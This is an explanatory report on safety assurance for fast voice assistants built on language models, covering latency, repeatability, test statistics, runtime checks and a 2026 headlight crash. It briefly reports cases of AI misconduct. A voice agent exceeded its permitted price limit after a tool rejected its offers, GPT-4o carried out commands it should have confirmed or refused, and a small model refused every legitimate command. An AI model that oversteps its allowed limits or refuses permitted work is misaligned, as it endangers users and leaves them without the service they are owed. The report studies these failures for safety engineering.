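# Safety assurance for fast-responding language-model assistants in cars and healthcare

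## Safety cases, language assistants and response time

A language model is a program that produces text, speech or commands piece by piece from the input it receives. Companies now use these models in car voice assistants and in telephone agents that call patients, whose users expect a reply within a second or two. In both settings, a wrong or late answer can cause harm. Engineers in nuclear power, rail and other hazardous industries write safety cases for their systems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. This method is poorly suited to language models because the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, and the company that sells the finished product has usually bought the model from someone else.

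### What the assistants do in 2026

On 28 April GM (2026) announced that it would bring Google's Gemini model to its cars from model year 2022 onward, about 4 million of them in the United States. Drivers can ask for a route with a coffee stop, dictate and translate messages, or rehearse a talk with their boss. *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter* (Agnihotri, 2026) presents Gemini as the successor to Google Assistant. On its product page, Google also lists climate and seat control and answers drawn from the owner's manual. On its help page, Google warns drivers that Gemini makes mistakes and that they should not rely on it in safety-related matters.

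That warning suits an assistant that picks music, but it suits GM's next project less well. Walford (2026), in *GM to Build It's Own AI in-Dash Assistant*, reported in August that GM was planning its own assistant, which would lock the doors, soften the ride and set the seats and climate in response to one spoken instruction. A misheard word can do more damage when a single instruction controls more functions.

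The comparable product in healthcare is a telephone agent. In *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) describe Polaris, which their company, Hippocratic AI, sells to health providers. They report that it had handled more than 10 million patient calls by April 2026. Polaris books appointments, asks about medicines and test results, and passes high-risk cases to people.

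### One request, step by step

When a driver says "clear the windscreen", most assistants handle the request in a cascade, a chain of separate programs that recognise speech, select a response and generate speech. Some newer systems use a single model that takes in speech and produces speech. According to *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026), the single model saves time and keeps information that a transcript loses.

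Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, timed both designs. They played recordings of one speaker to three telephone agents that haggle over freight prices, kept 77 calls for each, and put the clock at the listener's end of the line. Two of the agents were cascades, built with the open-source kits Pipecat and LiveKit. The third was GPT-Live, a single speech model from OpenAI. Freight is a long way from a windscreen, but the parts of the chain are the same:

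1. The software decides that the driver has finished talking. It usually waits for a stretch of silence. A short wait cuts people off, and a long one slows every reply. LiveKit's detector normally needed 578 milliseconds (ms), but in 31% of replies it registered the caller as still talking and ran to its limit of 2.5 seconds.
2. A speech recogniser produces the transcript. This took about 230 ms in both cascades, nearly always inside the silence of step 1, so it added nothing to the wait.
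3. The language model reads the transcript and begins its output, after about 680 ms.
4. If the request needs an action or a lookup, the output is a tool call, a command in a fixed format that other software carries out. Here it would switch on the windscreen heater. The model then usually runs again to word the reply, in the order that *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) sets out. A tool call added 0.9 to 1.1 seconds, more than any difference between the three agents.
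5. A synthesiser turns the reply into sound.

In the Salesforce tutorial *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the last step, speech synthesis, took about 220 ms to produce its first sound, with little variation. The language model's response time varied most, from 278 to 784 ms through a cloud service.

The same tutorial shows how designers reduce the chain's delay. If each program waits for the one before it to finish, the delays add up to roughly 400 + 800 + 400 = 1,600 ms. If the model passes on its first sentence while generating the second, the total falls to about 400 + 300 + 200 = 900 ms. Qiu and colleagues report a measured delay of 755 ms, the sum of 296 ms for the model's first output, 143 ms to complete a sentence and 316 ms for synthesis. This figure excludes speech recognition and the 700 ms of silence that their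 agent waits for before it does anything. With the silence included, the driver would wait about 1.5 seconds. The faster cascade in the freight test took 1.8 seconds when it needed no tool.

Published response times often leave out part of the listener's wait. Pipecat's own log understated the wait by 9% and LiveKit's by 22%, because neither counts the time sound takes to travel to and from the software. OpenAI gives 0.8 seconds for GPT-Live, while Popoca Moran and colleagues found a median wait of 2.4 seconds at the listener's end. Both figures can be right because they cover different parts of the same path. The measure that matters for safety is end-to-end latency, the time from the end of the user's request to the start of the spoken answer or action.

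Some ways of hiding response delays weaken the checks on what the assistant does. GPT-Live often began to speak before its tool had returned a result, and in one call it offered 24,000 pesos, above the permitted maximum of 21,000, after the tool had rejected the amounts it tried. The cascades had a different fault. When the recorded caller murmured "ok" while the agent was still talking, they sometimes took it as acceptance and registered a deal. Pipecat did this in 3 of 15 calls and LiveKit in 2 of 15. These counts are small and the test included no statistical analysis of them, but they are a reason for caution about any car in which a spoken "ok" is the only confirmation before a command takes effect.

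### Long reasoning, and models on board

A language model writes one token, a word or fragment of a word, at a time. A reasoning model writes a long stretch of working before its answer, and the user hears nothing until the working is done. The model that Qiu and colleagues ran on their own hardware took 34 ms per token, and at that pace 500 tokens of working would take 17 seconds. Passing on each sentence of the answer as soon as it is written does not shorten this wait, because the model has not yet started its answer.

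Henel, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Talk to Me, Jarvis*, saw this when they built a voice assistant at the Technical University of Munich for engineers who direct a driverless racing car. They tested a range of models on 85 written commands. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, classified 86% correctly and took 21 seconds on average. GPT-4o, which answers directly, classified 76% correctly and took 3.4 seconds. Both are old models by now, and distance to a data centre might explain part of the difference in response time. It cannot explain the difference on the team's own graphics card, where the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-7B took 4.1 seconds and Mistral 7B, which is about the same size, took 0.6.

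Most car assistants run the model in the cloud. GM's version of Gemini, for example, does not work without a connection to OnStar, the company's data service. A model that runs in the car removes that dependence. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes an assistant that listens, decides and speaks entirely on the device, which also keeps the user's speech there. However, a model on a device has to be smaller. *P/D-Device* (2025) explains that the processors in a portable device share a few gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with several billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), while a data centre can serve models with hundreds of billions. The small device also takes longer than the cloud to process the request before producing the first word, so running the model on board does not guarantee a faster reply. The network is also not always the main source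 of delay for a cloud model. About 1.4 seconds of GPT-Live's wait passed in the network and OpenAI's service together, but a round trip to the service's entry point took only 42 ms.

A small model does well if its job is narrow. Henel and colleagues in Munich trained Mistral 7B further on 17 kinds of racing command, which raised its accuracy to 97.6% (8 errors in 337 test commands) with an average response time of 1.39 seconds on a laptop. The test sentences came partly from GPT-4 and reached the model as text, so the test did not cover hesitations or engine noise. The cloud models had taken a different, smaller test and had no such training, which weakens the claim that the small model beat them. The model does not act alone, because the engineer has to confirm each command and separate software checks it again before it goes to the car.

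### Average, tail and deadline

An average can hide rare slow replies. If 99 replies take 0.9 seconds each and one takes 10 seconds, the average is still just under one second. Engineers therefore also report tail latency, the delay of the slowest responses, as a percentile such as P99, the delay that 99% of replies do not exceed. If each of GM's 4 million eligible cars handled one request a day, the slowest 1% would be 40,000 requests every day.

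In the freight test, Pipecat's median wait was 2.6 seconds and its 95th percentile was 4.6 seconds. Such figures have to come from timing the whole chain, not the separate steps, because the slow moments of different steps may not coincide. Even the medians of GPT-Live's four segments add up to 2,350 ms, while the measured median was 2,448 ms.

A deadline is the time after which a response is useless or dangerous, and it comes from the situation in which the user needs the response. In a moving car, distance makes it concrete:

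distance = speed × delay

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car travels 60 metres during a 2-second delay, before the assistant has started to do anything. Carrying out the command then takes more time. The formula can also give the deadline for a known distance. If an action has to begin within 45 metres at that speed, the deadline is 45 / 30 = 1.5 seconds. The table applies the formula to the delays above.

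| Measured delay | Seconds | Road covered at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues: from transcript to first sound | 0.76 | 23 m |
| Henel and colleagues: trained local model, average | 1.39 | 42 m |
| Popoca Moran and colleagues: Pipecat, median | 2.62 | 78 m |
| Popoca Moran and colleagues: Pipecat, 95th percentile | 4.55 | 137 m |
| Henel and colleagues: o3-mini, average | 21.08 | 632 m |

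Only the two freight rows include the listener's full wait. The Munich figures cover command classification but not speech recognition or the confirmation.

The deadline is softer on the telephone, where no vehicle is moving. People in conversation usually leave a gap of 0 to 200 ms between turns. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that longer silences lead patients to interrupt more, lose trust or give up, so they treat latency as a safety constraint. Their budget allows 150 to 300 ms to detect the end of speech and recognise it, about 500 ms for the model to begin and 100 to 200 ms for synthesis, which keeps the first sound within about a second. This target applies to the median call. It sets no limit for the slowest calls, which the company works on separately.

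### Hazards and the safety case

Safety engineers start from hazards, which are system states that could lead to harm. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a syringe pump running at the wrong dosage rate. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. A hazard can arise even when nothing breaks. For example, a speech recogniser that drops a word in a noisy cabin may be working as designed. The ISO standards for road vehicles call such a design limit a functional insufficiency.

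Industries began using safety cases in response to accidents. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale fire. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. Under this kind of regulation, the authority sets the goal, and the people who build and run the system argue how they meet it.

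In an invented example, a carmaker wants to let drivers switch the windscreen heater on and off by voice. The top claim of its safety case is that this function is acceptably safe in one model of car on public roads. The analysts find two hazards.

If the assistant mishears or makes up a command, it may turn the heater off while the car is moving, and the windscreen then mists over. The carmaker adds an interlock, a fixed rule outside the language model that blocks an action in given conditions. This one blocks any "off" command from the assistant unless the car is standing still. As evidence, testers send the "off" command to the heater's controller across the whole range of driving speeds and record that the heater stays on. The test does not depend on what the model writes, so the model's variability does not weaken the evidence.

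The heater may also come on too late, or never, after the driver asks. The requirement might be that 99.9% of requests take effect within 2 seconds. The evidence is a set of timings from real cars, measured from when the driver stops speaking to when the heater draws current, and it includes tests with weak mobile coverage and road noise. This evidence is weaker because it holds only for conditions like those tested. The carmaker therefore adds a button that works without the assistant, and tests it with the assistant shut down.

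Verification checks whether the system meets its stated requirements, such as 99.9% of the requests taking effect within 2 seconds. Validation checks whether those requirements suit real use. A system can pass verification and still fail validation, for example, if drivers in freezing fog need the heater sooner or ask for it in words that the tests didn't include.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a diagram language for safety cases that links claims to sub-claims, context and evidence. Arrows run from each claim down to whatever supports it. The heater case would look like this:

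| Element | Shape and place | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | Rectangle at the top | Voice control of the windscreen heater is acceptably safe |
| Context | Rounded box beside goal 1 | One model of car, public roads, all weathers |
| Strategy | Parallelogram under goal 1 | Argue over each hazard in turn |
| Goal 2 | Rectangle under the strategy | No spoken command switches the heater off while the car moves |
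| Evidence for goal 2 | Circle | Interlock test record |
| Goal 3 | Rectangle under the strategy | The heater comes on in time, by voice or by button |
| Evidence for goal 3 | Two circles | Timing record; button test |

A small diamond under a goal marks it as undeveloped, meaning the author has not yet supported it. This helps a critic see where the argument has gaps, but the notation cannot show whether the list of hazards is complete. Habli and colleagues address completeness in a separate argument about how the analysts searched for hazards and who reviewed the list.

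Their published example is a satellite system for detecting wildfires, which has two hazards, a missed fire and a false alarm. To address missed fires, the system must identify 95% of the active fires captured in satellite images of the area, locate them to within 200 metres and alert the emergency services within three hours of the start. It must also produce no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. The three-hour limit is a deadline in the same sense as the heater's 2-second limit.

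Safety cases have critics. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, the official review found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues favour the method but concede that there is little robust evidence that it works, and that industries adopt it largely because it seems sensible.

Their own proposal for AI is the BIG argument, short for balanced, integrated and grounded. Balanced means weighing safety against other values such as privacy and fairness, and considering who benefits and who bears the risk. Integrated means that a reader can trace the argument from harm to people down to technical detail. In one of their examples, a model for treating sepsis recommended sudden large changes in the dose of a blood-pressure drug in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made such changes in 3%. The researchers traced this hazard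 to the model's training objective and reduced the figure to 8% by changing the objective. Grounded means following the practices of older safety engineering, such as starting from hazards, describing the setting, and matching the effort to the risk. In GSN, the argument has an ethical module at the top, a module for the whole system below it, and under that separate modules for single-purpose and general-purpose models.

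### Upstream and downstream

The module for general-purpose models is the hardest for a carmaker or a hospital supplier to fill. McDermid and colleagues divide the work in two. The upstream company trains the general model and tests what it can do, for instance whether it would help somebody make a weapon, mostly without a particular use in mind. The downstream carmaker, device maker or hospital builds the model into a product and has to argue about hazards in one setting. The upstream company cannot do this in advance, because the hazards change with the setting. For example, the same humanoid robot needs a limit on its force in a care home, where it touches frail people, and a reliable way to disable it in a factory, where the people at risk are maintenance staff.

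The standards of proof also differ. Downstream engineers may aim for fewer than one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours. McDermid and colleagues note that in upstream tests at the time, attacks got past a model's safeguards in tens of percent of attempts. The two rates measure different things. A successful attack may not matter at all in a given product, but judging that requires context that upstream tests largely leave out.

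The downstream firm must argue for the safety of a part that it did not train and cannot inspect. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) explain that with earlier machine learning in cars, a manufacturer could require records from data collection through to the final test, but it has no say over the data or training of a purchased language model. For example, Carscoops' *GM Just Launched Google’s Gemini In Its Cars* reports that an outside company supplies the language model for GM's planned assistant and that GM has not named it.

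The downstream firm can still choose the model, test it inside the product, and add controls around it such as interlocks and runtime checks. A runtime check is a rule or a second model that inspects an output while the system is in use, before or after the output takes effect. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data are likely to share limitations, so the second may miss the errors it is meant to catch.

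## Why identical questions get different answers, and what tests can prove

An interlock on a windscreen heater does the same thing every time, so a tester can try it once at each speed and rely on the result. That approach fails with a language model, because the same question can get a different answer the next time. Some of this variation is deliberate. To produce each token, the model scores every candidate, and the software draws one at random, favouring high scores. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the highest-scoring candidate, so the same question should get the same answer.

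### One question, a thousand times

In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same question, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports a test of Qwen3-235B, a large open model. Engineers sent it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

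All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true and harmless. But each token depends on the text before it, so one different word can change everything that follows. The 992 answers that said "Queens, New York" also diverged from one another later.

Different answers to the same question start with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a model's scores come from a vast number of such sums, and the order of addition still affects the last digits.

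Identical questions can get different answers mainly because of how servers group requests. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Its software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. A driver's request can therefore get a different answer when more people are using the service, although no text passes from one request to another. Many engineers had instead blamed the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the models, because thousands of calculations run on them in parallel and may finish in any order. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this was not the main reason. When its engineers repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

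The fix is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This made all 1,000 answers identical, but it also makes the model slower. In a separate test with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens without the fix. It took 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one, about 60% longer than without it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used serving program, adopted the method the same month. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), they reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

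### Cheaper repeatability in 2026

On a shared server, the fix can also slow requests that don't need repeatable answers. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch of 11 requests in which only one needed a repeatable answer. The whole batch had to run through the slower routines, and the server's output fell by 56%. The LLM-42 system instead generates tokens with the ordinary, faster routines, recalculates them in a fixed order, and goes back wherever the results differ.

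*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of the fast routines and controls the batch instead. The system processes each prompt separately, then pads every batch with dummy entries to a constant size. For a batch of 32 requests, adding one token to each answer normally took 19.4 ms, compared with 88.4 ms using the fixed-order routines and 32.6 ms using CoRun. The dummy entries add little time on a busy server but a lot on a quiet one. With one active request and more than 64 places to fill, CoRun was slower than the fixed-order routines. Its designers meant it for large offline jobs, so it is poorly suited to an assistant that has to answer a single driver when the server is quiet.

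Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, gave each request a slot of constant width in a batch of constant size. This added only 5 to 7% to the running time in vLLM, another common serving program. Their most important result for cars concerns tool calls, the outputs that switch a heater or a headlight. Of 188 queries that should lead to a tool call, 2 (about 1%) produced a different call when only the other requests in the batch changed.

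Answers can vary even when a request runs alone, without batching. Qi and colleagues saw this on one type of GPU until they switched off one of the chip maker's routines. At the 280th token, a score had moved from 24.625 to 24.5, which was enough to put another token in first place. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the GPUs can also change the answers, most of all in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can change the many steps that follow. The repeatability claimed for CoRun and BlockLock therefore covers only one fixed set of hardware and software.

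A carmaker that rents its model may not be able to set the temperature to 0. In *CAR-bench*, Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026) tested models as in-car assistants for BMW and used a temperature of 0 where they could, but the providers of Claude and GPT-5 fixed it at 1 for the reasoning modes.

### Repeatable and still wrong

Repeatability lets engineers replay an incident exactly, and if an answer changes after a software update, they know the update caused it. But a repeatable answer can still be wrong. If a repeatable model answers a question with the wrong dose, it will give that dose to everyone who asks in the same words.

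People also word their questions differently from testers. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, gave four models multiple-choice questions about tissue slides, then reworded the questions without changing their meaning. The models' accuracy stayed the same, within the margin of error, yet between 8 and 23% of the answers changed. Wrong answers that became right cancelled out right answers that became wrong, so the average score hid the instability and is little help to a pathologist with one patient's slide.

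Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, compared the effects of repeating a question and rewording it. They gave eight models the same summaries of clinical trials and asked whether a treatment worked. When they asked the same question twice, the two answers reached the same conclusion in 76.2% of pairs. When they asked once whether it worked and once whether it did *not* work, agreement fell to 72.0%. Most of the disagreement was present even when the wording stayed the same, because the models ran at their default temperatures. A fully repeatable server would raise the first figure to 100%, but a patient who phrased the question pessimistically could still get a different answer.

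Turning off random sampling only during testing can hide a danger. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that produces a harmful answer in 1% of random draws. A test at temperature 0 produces only the top-scoring answer, so it can miss this risk completely. If 16 people send the prompt to a product that samples at random, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%. Testers therefore need to run the model with the same settings that customers will get.

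Consistency is some evidence of correctness. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) covers 1,140 runs in which six models used tools to carry out tasks. When a model chose the same tools in the same order from run to run, it was correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% when its choices varied more. Even in the consistent cases, almost one result in ten was wrong.

### What a clean test proves

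Suppose an assistant fails on a fraction *p* of requests, and a tester tries *n* requests independently of each other. The chance that all of them succeed is

(1 − p)^n

A clean test is therefore possible even if *p* is fairly high, as long as *n* is small. The usual way to put a limit on *p* is to find the failure rate at which a clean test would be a 5% fluke. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

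p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Any failure rate above the bound would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests.

| Clean trials | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

An assistant that fails on nearly one request in ten can still pass 30 trials in a row. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. At that rate, there would still be 400 failures a day if each of GM's 4 million eligible cars handled one request daily. McDermid and colleagues mention a target for downstream engineers of one unsafe failure in a million operations, which would take 3 million trials without a failure to show.

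The first row of the table comes from *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its 202 scenarios each require a model to decide how to handle a spoken command in a car, for example by carrying it out, refusing, asking for confirmation or calling for help. GPT-4o and two Gemini models recognised all 16 emergencies. Afroze and colleagues caution that 16 is a small number, and by the formula, each model might still miss one emergency in six.

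The bound is higher when failures do occur. In 161 of the scenarios, the right decision was something other than carrying out the command at once. GPT-4o carried out 2 of those commands anyway, a measured rate of 1.2% with a 95% bound of about 3.9%. A count of unsafe actions means little without a count of useful ones. A small Llama model with only general safety instructions made no such error in 161 attempts, but it also refused all 41 commands that it should have carried out.

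### When the formula does not apply

The bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the model stays the same. Each assumption is hard to meet with a language model.

Repeating a phrase to a perfectly repeatable model does not create an independent trial. If a tester sends three phrases ten times each and sees no failures, the record contains 30 clean results but only three trials, because the other 27 results could not have come out differently. The upper bound on the failure rate for three trials is 63%. With random sampling, the repeats add evidence, but only about those three phrases. Thirty different phrases from thirty people would be much stronger evidence.

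The requirement for realistic inputs is harder still to meet. *Voice Agents* (2026) cites results in which commercial systems that take in speech directly completed 31 to 51% of tasks with clean recordings and 26 to 38% under realistic conditions. A bound from clean recordings would not have covered the noisy ones, nor does any bound cover situations that the test leaves out. If 2% of real requests come while a child is shouting in the back seat, and the test includes none of these, the assistant could fail on every one of them and still pass 30,000 trials.

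Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, listed 18 features of requests to an assistant that controls a car's climate, lighting and windows. The features include politeness, slang, filler words, and words that a speech recogniser might confuse with similar-sounding ones. They combine into 1.87 billion kinds of request. No tester can try them all, so the team used a guided search. The software runs a set of requests, keeps those that come closest to failure, mixes and alters their features, and tries again. In nearly all of the set-ups tested, which included a BMW prototype, the guided searches found substantially more failures than random testing did.

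A random test can thus miss failures that a guided search would find. However, the search's failure count is not a failure rate, because the search is designed to find failures. A safety case can use guided search to discover how the assistant fails and a random sample of real requests to estimate how often. Sorokin and colleagues ran more than a million tests in 48 days of computing time, so large-scale testing is feasible, at least for typed requests and a simulated car.

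The last assumption can fail because a cloud model can change overnight. The upstream company may release a new version or move the old one to other GPUs, which is enough to change some answers. A carmaker then cannot assume that 30,000 clean results from before the change still apply, because they came from a different system. It can ask its supplier for a fixed version and notice of changes, and it can rerun its tests after each change.

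### Deadlines and the slowest reply

The same arithmetic applies to delays. Feakins and colleagues report each model's mean and maximum delay over 30 spoken driving commands, which is a realistic size for a latency test. If one reply in 1,000 takes ten seconds, the chance that 30 runs include such a reply is 1 − 0.999^30, or about 3%. Even if one reply in 100 were that slow, 74% of 30-run tests would include no such reply. After 30 runs, a tester can be 95% confident only that at least about 90% of replies are no slower than the slowest one observed.

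The invented heater case in the previous section required 99.9% of requests to take effect within 2 seconds. To support that claim with 95% confidence, the carmaker needs 2,995 runs, all of them on time. If one is late, it needs about 4,700 in total.

Slow replies also tend to arrive together, which again breaks the assumption of independence. Zhao and colleagues saw this on their server, where requests behind a long prompt had to wait for it to finish. The share of requests delayed this way may range from none in a thousand on a quiet evening to nearly all during ten minutes of heavy traffic. Timings for a safety case should therefore cover different hours, places and network conditions. Benchmarks for faster serving often leave out this variation, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their timings do not measure queueing or tail latency.

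The stages of the chain combine in a way that catches people out. Suppose speech recognition, the language model and speech synthesis each finish within their allotted time in 99% of runs. If their delays are independent, all three are on time in

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 97.03%

of runs, so about 3 in 100 have at least one late stage. If the delays always coincide, for example because a weak mobile signal slows everything at once, the figure is 99%. If they never coincide, it is 97%. A late stage doesn't always make the reply late, since another stage may finish early and make up for it. But a designer who wants all three on time in 99.9% of runs, and who assumes independence, has to demand 99.97% from each.

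More stages increase the delay. *Policy as Code* (2026) notes that an in-car agent can make independent tool calls together, but a call that needs the result of an earlier one usually requires another run of the model. A request such as "take me to my next meeting" may need the calendar, then the address, then a route. At 1.1 seconds per run, which Kirmayr and colleagues measured for Gemini 2.5 Flash, three runs in a row take 3.3 seconds. At GPT-5's 22.7 seconds per run, they take more than a minute.

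### A time budget for runtime checks

Since testing cannot show that every answer will be safe, designers add runtime checks, and these use up time as well. A worked example shows how much. The figures below come from different systems, so the totals are only a rough guide:

- 0.6 seconds for the software to decide that the user has finished speaking, as with LiveKit's detector
- 0.3 seconds for the model to begin, close to what Qiu and colleagues measured
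- 20 ms for each token after that, as in Zhao and colleagues' standard server, for an answer of three sentences with 20 tokens each
- 0.3 seconds for the first sound, again from Qiu and colleagues
- for the check, either 10 ms for a simple rule (an assumed figure) or 0.9 seconds for a second model

The last figure is from *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026), in which a small model took 0.88 seconds to grade each answer from an in-car assistant and made some errors.

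Each sentence takes 0.4 seconds to write and the whole answer 1.2 seconds. Without a check, the user hears the first sound after 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.6 seconds.

| When the check runs | First sound, with a rule | First sound, with a second model |
|---|---|---|
| On the whole answer, before speech | 2.4 s | 3.3 s |
| On each sentence, before it is spoken | 1.6 s | 2.5 s |
| After speech has begun | 1.6 s | 1.6 s |

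Checking the whole answer before the user receives it is the safest arrangement and the slowest. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an in-car agent that works this way. The model proposes an action or reply, a program with fixed rules lists its faults, and the program then checks the revised version before anything reaches the driver. Revision causes most of the delay. In the example above, a second draft and a second check by a model would add 2.4 seconds, for a total wait of 5.7 seconds. If the checker rejects one draft in 20, the average wait grows by only 0.12 seconds, but 5% of users wait more than three times as long as they would for an unchecked answer. Playing a recorded phrase such as "I can't help with that" instead of revising the draft would be faster.

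Checking sentence by sentence saves 0.8 seconds at the start. The later checks add no delay for the user, because a 20-token sentence takes about five seconds to speak and the next one is ready long before then. The weakness is that a sentence can be safe only when heard with another. "You can take another tablet tonight" may pass, and so may "unless you have already had four today". If the second fails its check for some other reason, or the patient interrupts, the patient hears only the first.

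Running the check after speech has begun adds no delay for the user. In the example, the second model finishes checking the first sentence 0.6 seconds after the first sound, when the user has heard perhaps two words, and the whole answer after 1.4 seconds, or about four words. If it finds an error, the assistant can stop and correct itself. That may be acceptable for a restaurant's opening hours, but it is risky for a dose, because the check is sometimes slow and people may act on the beginning of a sentence.

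This leniency is unsuitable for commands, because an assistant can correct something it said but can't undo a second with the headlights off. Commands are sent as tool calls, which are short and have a fixed format, so a rule can check an entire call in milliseconds. The time pressure comes mainly from checking free-form speech, where rules are least effective and developers are most tempted to add a second model as a checker.

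A designer also has to decide what the assistant does when the check misses its deadline. If the assistant answers anyway, a check that is on time in 99% of cases leaves one answer in 100 unchecked, probably at the busiest moments. If it stays silent, the safety check becomes a new cause of missing replies. The better choice depends on the hazard, so the safety case has to include that choice, and testers have to slow the check down deliberately to see what the assistant does.

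Making answers repeatable also adds to the response time. With the fixed-order routines in Zhao and colleagues' test, each token took 88.4 ms, so the first sentence would take 1.8 seconds. Even without a safety check, the answer would start after 3.0 seconds, later than an ordinary answer with a second model checking each sentence. For a live assistant, the check seems a better use of the time, and repeatable runs can be reserved for laboratory testing.

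### Several answers and a vote

Another check is to generate several answers and take the one most of them agree on. If the model writes three answers one after another, the wait triples. At the delays per model call that Kirmayr and colleagues measured, three answers would take 3.3 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 16 seconds with Claude Sonnet 4 and 68 seconds with GPT-5. If three copies run side by side, the wait is only as long as the slowest copy takes, but the amount of computing triples.

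Waiting for all three copies makes late answers more common. If each copy is on time in 99% of runs, all three are on time in 97%. It is faster to act as soon as two copies agree, since at least two are on time in 99.97% of runs, provided that the copies do not share a queue. Waiting for two matching answers works well for tool calls, which a program can compare word for word. Spoken answers can mean the same thing in different words, so comparing them takes another model and, in the budget above, another 0.9 seconds. The assistant also can't start speaking the first sentence early, because it has to finish whole answers before it can compare them.

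Voting improves accuracy only if the errors are scattered. If three independent answers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Kirmayr and colleagues' results suggest that errors are often not scattered. They gave 50 ambiguous in-car requests to GPT-5, three times each. It handled 68% correctly at least once but only 36% correctly all three times. Voting cannot improve the results for the 36% that always succeeded or the 32% that always failed. It could help with the remaining 32%, but only where two of the three attempts were right. Voting could not help at all on a fully repeatable server at temperature 0, because the three answers would be identical.

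## The Lynk & Co headlight crash of February 2026

A fixed rule can check a spoken command before it takes effect. In February 2026, a car in China had no effective rule of this kind for its headlights, and its driver crashed in the dark.

The car was a Z20, a compact electric SUV from Lynk & Co, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely. On 25 February its driver was driving on an unlit highway and asked the voice assistant to turn off the reading lights. The headlights went off as well. The driver asked the assistant to turn them back on, without success, and the car hit a guardrail. Nobody was injured.

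Two posts on the Chinese social network Weibo support this account (Ismail, 2026, *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*). One contains a dashcam recording of the crash. In the other, Mu Jun, a Lynk & Co sales executive, confirmed the incident.

Sources disagree about the time of the crash. CleanTechnica's *Cars Shouldn’t Control Critical Safety Systems With Chatbots* (2026) puts it at 1 a.m. The news service Internet Info Agency (2026) first reported that it happened in the early hours, then two days later reported that it happened in the evening. It was dark either way, so the hour makes little difference to the analysis.

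The difference in the command's wording matters more. According to Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026), the request was to "turn off the reading light". In Internet Info Agency's account of 1 March, it was "turn off all reading lights", which the system took to mean all the vehicle's lights. At least in English, missing the word "reading" in the second version is enough to cause this mistake, while the first version would require a bigger error.

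Accounts of the assistant's reply also differ. CleanTechnica quotes it as "This function is temporarily unavailable", while InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* gives "operation could not be completed". Internet Info Agency reported on 27 February that the assistant had not responded to several attempts to wake it. Rejecting a command and failing to wake are different faults, and Lynk & Co would need its own logs to tell which occurred.

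### Was it a language model?

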